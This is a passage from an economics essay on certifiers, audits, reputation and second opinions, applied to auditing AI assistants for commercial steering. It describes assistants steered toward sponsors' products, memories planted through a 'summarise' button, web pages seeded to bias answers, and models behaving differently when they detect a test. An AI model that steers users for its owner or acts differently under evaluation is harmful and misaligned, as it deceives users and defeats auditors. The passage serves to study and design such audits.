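The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the first 28 certified sites was untrustworthy, but 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. These figures assume that each site behaved the same way throughout. If they are right, reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation that worse sites later exploited.

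A competitor, BBBOnLine, also charged websites but examined applicants more closely. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data (about 1 percent) failed, but the sample is too small for the difference from uncertified sites to be statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 privacy seals and later stopped taking new applicants.

### The Good Housekeeping seal

*The Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval* (Strach and Russell, 2003) says that the American magazine *Good Housekeeping* began testing household products for a fee in 1902. The magazine soon accepted advertisements only for products that had passed, and it reportedly turned away $196,000 of the $240,000 in advertising offered in the first year. From 1909, manufacturers could print a "Tested and Approved" seal on their packaging.

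Thirty years later the magazine carried more advertising than any other women's magazine. In August 1939 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of issuing misleading seals and guarantees and publishing "grossly exaggerated and false claims", as Time's *Embarrassed Housekeeper* reported. One medicine was advertised as destroying the "pimple germ" in sixty seconds. The magazine had also run a "free" shopping service for readers while taking a commission of at least 5 percent on whatever they bought, as the owner of an AI assistant might.

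The Commission ruled against the magazine after a 21-month fight, according to Time's *Tested & Not Approved*. It found that the seal had vouched only for a product's construction and chemical composition, while readers believed the product would do what the advertisement promised. The leading witnesses included the publisher of one rival magazine and the editor of another, and both magazines had advertised some of the same products.

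The publisher then dropped "Tested and Approved", promised a replacement or refund instead, and limited the seal to products advertised in the magazine. Strach and Russell found signs that the public still thought the seal meant more than that. A refund at least puts the certifier's own money at risk, whereas TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates. But buyers will claim a refund only if they can tell that the product has failed.

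### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's judge how likely a bond is to default, and earn most of their money from the companies and banks that sell the bonds. Before 2008, the agencies gave their top rating to many complicated mortgage bonds. An analyst at one agency wrote in April 2007 that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Large numbers of the top-rated mortgage bonds later collapsed.

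Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, quote this email and model the conflict of interest behind it. Their article appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012. In the model, an issuer sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others understand the agency's incentives. If an agency knowingly overrates a bond that then defaults, investors ignore its ratings in future. With one agency, and in simplified notation, it inflates a rating when

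αG − N > qρ

Here α is the share of trusting investors, G is what the issuer would gain from a top rating if everyone believed it, and N is what the issuer would gain with no rating. The value of the agency's reputation is ρ, and q is the chance that a bond the agency thinks is bad will default.

Suppose G is 32 million dollars, N is 22 million, q is 0.38 and ρ is 15 million. Lying then costs the agency 5.7 million dollars on average. If 80 percent of investors are trusting, a false rating is worth only 3.6 million to the issuer, so the agency is honest. If 90 percent are trusting, it is worth 6.8 million, so the agency inflates the rating. A boom also encourages inflated ratings, because it makes defaults less likely. If q fell to 0.2 and nothing else changed, lying would cost 3 million and the agency would lie at either level of trust.

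More trust makes the agency more tempted to lie here because its reputation has a fixed value. Bolton and colleagues also consider a two-period version in which the agency's reputation is worth what it can earn from later ratings. More trust then raises the gain from lying and the loss from exposure in the same proportion, as it did for the assistant's owner when the chance of detection stayed the same. Whether the agency lies in this version depends on how much it cares about future profits.

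Adding a second rating agency can make matters worse, because an issuer that receives a good rating and a bad one will publish only the good one. The market as a whole does worse with two honest agencies than with one, but better than with a single agency that inflates its ratings.

Several studies cited by Bolton and colleagues fit the model. Griffin and Tang found that agencies often adjusted the results of their risk models for such bonds, usually upward. Ashcraft and colleagues found that ratings of mortgage bonds were least accurate at the peak of the property boom, and He and colleagues found that large issuers got more favourable ratings. Some of the bad ratings were surely honest mistakes. The president of Standard & Poor's said that his agency had underestimated the losses because of the historical data it used, but the limits of the data don't explain why large issuers got better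 ratings.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main credit rating agencies to agree to charge issuers in advance, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide ratings they dislike unless agencies have to publish every one. An agency that has already been paid also has less reason to work carefully, so somebody needs to supervise its methods.

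### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more thorough reform. Industrial plants there already had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying about 24,000 for an audit, so many auditors probably never took all the readings.

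Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a common pool.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning.
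4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so hiring more honest auditors doesn't fully explain the improvement.

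Because the experiment introduced all four changes together, it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe an auditor who was paid a flat fee if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating them would achieve little if lenient auditors still won the next contract. The reform also relied on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. An accurate report on an AI assistant might have less effect if neither regulators nor users acted on it.

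### Who pays, who chooses and who checks again

| Certifier | Who paid | Who chose the certifier | Did anyone repeat the checks? | Did the test cover what people relied on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | The website | The website | Rarely | Only partly |
| *Good Housekeeping* before 1941 | Manufacturers, through fees and advertising | The manufacturer | Not routinely | Only partly |
| Credit agencies before 2008 | The issuer, if it liked the rating | The issuer | No, but defaults exposed some errors | Yes, but with poor data |
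| Gujarat auditors, old rules | The plant | The plant | Rarely | Yes |
| Gujarat auditors, new rules | A common pool | Chance | Yes, a fifth of them | Yes |

Payment by the party under review doesn't always corrupt a certifier. *Good Housekeeping* turned away most of its advertising at first, and BBBOnLine also charged fees. The risk of corruption is greatest when the party under review also chooses the certifier and can leave after a bad result. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by issuers had more business at stake.

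*Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products such as cars and washing machines, avoids this pressure by taking no advertising and relying largely on its readers for money. Readers could fund tests of AI assistants in the same way. But people can learn the results without subscribing, so such a tester will usually raise less money than its work is worth to the public. It also can't make an assistant's owner reveal its contracts with sellers.

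### Testing an assistant for steering

Auditors could look for steering by asking an assistant the same question with and without a commercial interest present and comparing the advice. The Brookings researchers instead recorded which ads ChatGPT showed to different accounts.

In the example of the two index funds, suppose the assistant's owner earns a commission on the one that charges 0.7 percent. The auditors ask 1,000 times which fund to buy with the commission in place, and another 1,000 times after removing every trace of it from the model's instructions. If the assistant recommends the expensive fund 36 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second, the commission has probably changed between 2 and 10 answers in every 100. The auditors then move the commission to the cheaper fund. If the recommendations shift toward that fund, an honest preference for one provider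 can't be the explanation.

Detecting smaller biases requires many more questions. To have a good chance of detecting a change of one percentage point, the auditors would have to ask roughly 33,000 times with the commission and as many times without it. The effort could be worthwhile, because a one-point bias would affect 10,000 of every million people who asked.

Auditors can use the same method to detect influence by outsiders. They can hide a suspicious group of web pages from the assistant, or delete a memory that a company has planted, and see whether the recommendation changes.

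A preference that the owner built in during training is harder to find, because it remains after auditors remove the commission from the model's instructions. Auditors could compare versions of the model from before and after the owner signed the contract, but a new version usually differs in other ways too. So they also need questions with known right answers, such as a choice between funds that differ only in their fees. For questions about full-body scans, a panel of doctors would have to agree on what each imaginary patient needed.

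An audit result also goes out of date when the owner changes the model. A new test account lacks the history of a user who has confided in an assistant for a year. An owner could steer only users whose history shows that they accept the first answer, and auditors who always played careful shoppers would never detect the steering.

Owners may also behave better when they expect a test. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters that day. An AI model may also respond differently to a question that looks like a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists it among the limits of testing only a finished model.

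Auditors working inside the company could avoid several of these problems by replaying real conversations. They could draw a random sample, remove the payment and regenerate the answers from the same memories and web pages. They would need strict privacy rules and could publish only the totals.

### The assessors now inside AI companies

Two leading AI companies have recently given outsiders internal access, though to study safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI.

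| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Staff | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and records |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research publishes two reports |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

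EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have company equipment and a workspace, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) confirms that Anthropic cannot block their reports. But the right to redact can matter a lot. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the missing evidence.

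Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo Research's right to describe the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. However, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

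NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

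Neither arrangement meets the standard set in Gujarat, because each company chose its own assessors. Anthropic does require its assessors to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this kind of independence isn't enough, since Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. He also quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

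The assessors' published plans don't cover commercial bias. For example, Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A model that follows its owner's instruction to favour a sponsor could pass a test of whether it obeys its owner.

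Much of the access would still suit an audit for steering, which needs old versions of the model, its instructions and its training data. The auditors would also have to see the owner's contracts with sellers. The main result would be the percentage of recommendations that change when the payment is removed. The owner could publish that figure without revealing how it trains its models, so redactions would do less damage than they did to METR's report. A regulator could apply the Gujarat rules by charging every owner a levy, assigning auditors at random and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests.

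## Reputation, ratings and second opinions

Auditors need a company's cooperation to see its contracts and old models, but customers can leave an advisor that has treated them badly without anyone's permission, and the fear of losing them may keep it honest. For this to work, a customer has to notice the bad advice and then either warn others or stay away, which requires an alternative. A diner can do all of this after one bad meal. The saver with the more expensive index fund could also leave her assistant and post a complaint, but she doesn't know that its advice was bad.

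### What earns repeat business

Experts care about repeat business even when customers can't judge their work, but they may compete for it by lowering fees rather than by being more honest. The garages that inspected Schneider's Subaru didn't treat him significantly better when he posed as a newcomer looking for a regular mechanic, but their average diagnosis fee was about 37 percent lower, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. Schneider's explanation is that customers see the fee straight away but can't easily tell whether they needed the repair.

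Repeat business can encourage wrong answers. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that California drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to an emissions-testing garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Garages that failed many cars also attracted fewer customers. Most drivers want a pass whether or not their car is clean, so a garage has a reason to be lenient.

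A public record of what each expert recommended can distort advice as well as improve it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give the example of a mechanic whose last two customers happened to need new engines. If the next customer needs one too, he may do a smaller repair to avoid a reputation for always replacing engines. Grosskopf and Sarin found hardly any sign of this effect in the laboratory, though the benefits of reputation were also smaller than theory predicted.

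Concern for reputation can also discourage experts from using helpful tools. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) reports an experiment with 300 people that let experts rent software that could raise the accuracy of their diagnoses to 90 percent. Skilled experts were right 75 percent of the time without the software, yet they were much less likely to rent it than unskilled experts. They seem to have feared that customers would see renting it as a sign of incompetence.

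### Ratings of computer repair shops

Online ratings let customers learn from one another, but most reviewers of a credence good can't tell whether the expert cheated them. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) tested whether ratings help anyway. They loosened the memory modules in laptops, so that the laptops beeped and wouldn't start, and took them to German repair shops. A technician only had to push the modules back in to fix the laptop.

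Researchers took a broken laptop to 58 shops in Berlin that had at least three reviews on Yelp or Google. Every shop fixed it. The better-rated half charged 43 euros on average and the other half charged 60, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The ratings therefore didn't predict better repairs, but a customer could have used them to find a cheaper shop.

An earlier round of 117 repairs in five other cities suggests that some shops were cheating customers rather than simply charging higher prices. In that round, customers emailed the shop first, and some included a guess about the fault or a price limit. A website that interprets a computer's beeps had listed the memory as the most likely cause and the main board as the second most likely.

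| What the customer told the shop | Average bill in euros |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the price | 38 |
| It may be the memory (correct) | 45 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than 50 euros | 47 |
| It may be the main board (wrong) | 85 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than 200 euros | 87 |

A single 450-euro bill raised the average for the wrong guess, which would otherwise have been 67 euros. Even so, customers who guessed wrong or set a high limit paid significantly more than those who said nothing, while a correct guess didn't lower the bill. The wrong guess shouldn't have made the work take longer, and 26 of 30 shops agreed in a later survey. Shops with many bad ratings raised their bills the most in response to a wrong guess or a high limit, which looks more like exploitation than generally high prices.

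These customers fared worse than the students in Chinese hospitals whose knowledge of antibiotics reduced their prescriptions. The students knew something specific and correct, but when a customer said "it may be the memory," a shop could still claim that a module needed replacing. Someone with a tentative diagnosis from an AI assistant may do better not to mention it at the repair shop, at least when a technician can easily find the fault.

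Two research assistants each read about 3,000 reviews of the Berlin shops to see what the star ratings depended on. Complaints about unfriendly staff and failed repairs mattered most, and comments on price mattered less. The ratings still gave information about prices, apparently because friendlier shops also tended to overcharge less. This link could easily be absent for AI assistants, because an owner can train one to be friendly to everybody, including the users it steers, at almost no cost.

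Yelp's software had rejected 77 percent of the reviews as less reliable. The rejected reviews gave the shops 4.3 stars on average, compared with 3.9 for the reviews Yelp recommended. Shops with more praise in the recommended reviews charged less, but shops with more praise in the rejected ones charged more. We would expect this if the worst shops bought or wrote some of their own reviews, though a rejected review isn't necessarily fake.

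### Financial advisers with a record

A record of proven misconduct should be a better warning than a star rating. Anyone can look up American financial advisers' misconduct records on BrokerCheck, a free website. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used it to follow all 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. They counted events such as criminal offences, regulatory penalties and disputes settled in the customer's favour. About 7 percent of advisers had at least one on their record, and the median settlement was $40,000.

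Employers did react to misconduct by financial advisers. According to *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019), almost half of the advisers who committed misconduct had left their jobs by the following year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Overall, about three quarters of offenders were still working as advisers the year after.

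Between a quarter and a third of advisers with a misconduct record were repeat offenders. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues in the same firm and county in the same year. A client could therefore have avoided a good deal of risk by taking a few minutes to look up advisers on BrokerCheck.

The firms that hired these advisers tended to employ other offenders already and were less likely to dismiss advisers for new misconduct. Egan and colleagues argue that such firms survive because many clients don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary savers than at those with wealthy or professional clients. It was also 19 percent more common in counties with below-average incomes and education than elsewhere. These patterns fit the explanation but don't prove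 it, since clients in different places also buy different products.

BrokerCheck covers only misconduct that somebody noticed. An adviser who put every client into the fund at 0.7 percent could have a spotless record. AI assistants would add another problem, because companies replace their models every few months. If each new model started with a clean record, a company could shed a bad reputation more easily than a dismissed adviser can, so a useful record would have to follow the company.

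### Shopping agents that check past claims

People who never look up a record could have software do it for them. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, simulated a market in which each shopper has a personal AI agent. The agent sends the shopper's request to six competing platforms, and each platform proposes one product and explains why it fits. The agent picks three proposals and ranks them, and the shopper decides whether to buy. AI models played every role, using requests based on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and sports equipment.

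Two of the six platforms exaggerated by writing confidently and playing down drawbacks, though they couldn't invent facts. Two others stressed evidence and limitations, and the last two balanced benefits against drawbacks. When agents had only the current proposals to judge by, the exaggerating platforms won 73 to 78 percent of the top places, although they made only a third of the proposals.

In another version, the agent kept a record of each platform's reliability. After a purchase, a model wrote a review as the shopper, and the agent's software compared it with what the platform had promised. The exaggerating platforms' share of top places fell to between 36 and 41 percent. Shoppers also became about 6 percentage points more likely to buy the product that the real customer had chosen and rated highly. This improvement was much smaller than the change in ranking because shoppers could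 already choose products lower on the list.

The software scored platforms on whether their claims were accurate, not on whether the shopper liked the product. One platform recommended a guitar speaker but warned that it was really made for a bass guitar. The shopper found the sound disappointing and returned the speaker, but the platform got a high reliability score because its warning was right. Under ordinary star ratings, the platform would probably have received a lower score despite its honesty.

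This works only if the buyer can tell whether a claim was true. A guitarist can hear that a speaker is bad, but the saver with the expensive fund would confirm in her review everything the assistant had told her about the provider's long record. An agent that relied on her review would go on trusting the source of the bad advice. The platforms in the simulation also never changed their behaviour, so none of them did what Sobel's theory of credibility predicts, which is to build up a good record and exploit it later.

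Hong and colleagues also tested whether it helps agents to share their records. Over the first 50 requests, spread across all the shoppers, the exaggerating platforms won 57 percent of the top places when each agent kept its own record and 39 percent when all of them shared one. After 200 requests, or roughly 17 per shopper, the difference had almost disappeared. Sharing should therefore matter most for things people rarely buy, such as pensions.

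### When a second opinion keeps experts honest

A customer who can't judge one expert's advice can still compare it with another's. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, showed that such second opinions can lead experts to specialise. A garage that does only small repairs, like the rival that undercut the flat fee in the earlier example, gains nothing by calling a small fault big, because it would then have to send the driver elsewhere. But it must be liable for its work, or it could call a big fault small and charge for a repair that doesn't fix it.

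Without specialisation, honesty is hard to sustain in Wolinsky's model even if a second opinion costs almost nothing. *Search in Credence Goods Markets* (Liu and Moriya, 2025) explains why. If customers expect every expert to be honest, they have no reason to pay for a second opinion, and if nobody gets one, an expert can call every fault big without being found out.

Liu and Moriya found a way out of this trap. Customers may visit several experts for other reasons, such as finding a doctor they get on with, and discover by accident that the first one exaggerated. Suppose all experts are honest, and getting on with a doctor is worth between 0 and 100 dollars to a patient, with every value equally likely. If each visit costs s dollars, the patient should keep looking until she finds a doctor worth at least v, where

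s = (100 − v)²/200

If a visit costs 2 dollars, v is 80, so four out of five patients see a second doctor. If it costs 32 dollars, v is 20 and only one in five does. A doctor who exaggerates risks losing many more patients when visits are cheap. Doctors can stay honest in the model if visits are cheap enough and exaggeration isn't too profitable.

Better matching can weaken this protection. Suppose a website steers patients away from doctors worth less than 50 dollars to them. Patients are then happier with the first doctor they see, and if a visit costs 2 dollars, the share who see a second doctor falls from 80 to 72 percent. An AI assistant that remembers its user's tastes and circumstances may have the same effect, because a satisfied user has little reason to try another assistant and come across a different answer.

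Making second opinions easier to get doesn't always help either. *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models customers who compare both recommendations and prices. If most experts are honest, making search slightly easier can increase cheating, because it mainly cuts the profit on honest small repairs. Once search is easy enough, competition forces every expert to be honest. Asking a second AI assistant takes a minute and is often free, so AI advice should be close to this latter case.

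In an experiment, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, found that experts overtreated significantly less when customers could pay for a second opinion. When second opinions were cheaper, customers got more of them, but overtreatment fell no further. The market as a whole gained only when second opinions were cheap, because the cost of expensive ones offset the savings from less overtreatment. In a related experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, described by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, second opinions also made correct treatment more likely.

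Outside the laboratory, merely mentioning another expert has done little. It made no significant difference to the Swiss dentists. In German computer shops, Bindra and colleagues found that customers who said they had already been elsewhere got neither better repairs nor lower prices. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that a shop may see such a customer as tired of searching and likely to accept the next offer. Indian insurance agents did give better advice when a customer mentioned a bad recommendation from a rival, but perhaps only because they thought the customer had already rejected that policy. A second opinion probably helps most when the customer actually gets it and compares it with the first. Germany has entitled patients to a free second opinion before certain operations since 2016, and some Swiss insurers give a 10 to 15 percent discount to customers who promise to get one.

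### Whether a second assistant is independent

Pesendorfer and Wolinsky modelled customers who can't see whether an expert has made an effort, so they look for two matching diagnoses. With very many possible diagnoses, two careless experts would almost never guess the same one, so a match shows that both did the work. But two AI assistants can agree without checking anything if both repeat the same web page.

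Suppose each of two assistants picks the better of two funds 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree in 68 percent of cases, and their shared answer is right 94 percent of the time (0.64 / 0.68). Suppose instead that in half of all cases the second assistant gives the same answer as the first because both rely on the same pages. They then agree in 84 percent of cases, but their shared answer is right only 86 percent of the time (0.72 / 0.84), so the user should trust their agreement less.

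Two good models should agree often, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether a second opinion is worth having. Researchers would need to measure how often the models make the same mistake. Hong and colleagues' simulation offers partial evidence. They repeated it for sports equipment with four models from three developers, and without records all four gave exaggerating platforms more than their fair third of the top places, with shares from 46 to 78 percent. The models had a common weakness, but to very different degrees, and the results don't show whether the same proposals misled them.

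Asking a second assistant helps more when the first assistant's owner is behind the bad advice than when an outsider is. If an owner steers users towards a partner's fund, another company's assistant will probably not favour the same fund, unless the seller pays both companies. But if an outsider has filled the web with favourable pages, both assistants may read them. The user can reduce this risk by asking for the fees and checking them on the providers' own sites, or by asking a person whose knowledge doesn't come from a web search.

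### Comparing answers across users

One advantage of reputation with AI assistants is that millions of people use the same assistant, so evidence from any of them counts for or against the same owner. Dental patients who compare experiences have mostly seen different dentists.

Suppose an honest assistant would recommend the more expensive fund to 30 percent of savers and a captured one would recommend it to 60 percent. A user who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her assistant is captured should raise that estimate only to 18 percent if it recommends the expensive fund to her. If 20 similar savers compared their answers and 12 had received that recommendation, the estimate should rise to 84 percent, even if they knew nothing about the funds except their fees.

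At present only the owner can easily make this comparison, because conversations are private. Personalisation also makes it harder, because the owner can say that two savers got different recommendations because their circumstances differ. The comparison therefore has to involve people with similar ages, savings and plans. A consumer organisation could ask its members to donate the answers they receive to a few standard questions. It would have to protect their privacy and guard against false reports from sellers, some of whom already write fake reviews of their rivals.

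Exposure deters an owner only if users then leave, and an assistant's memory gives them a reason to stay. Someone who switches after two years has to explain their health, family and finances again. Owners could make switching easier by letting users take their stored memories to a competitor. But those memories may include one that a company planted through a "summarise" button, which would give the new assistant the same bias as the old one. For a second opinion, it is safer to start with an empty memory and type in only the relevant facts, such as the saver's age and how much she can put aside each year.
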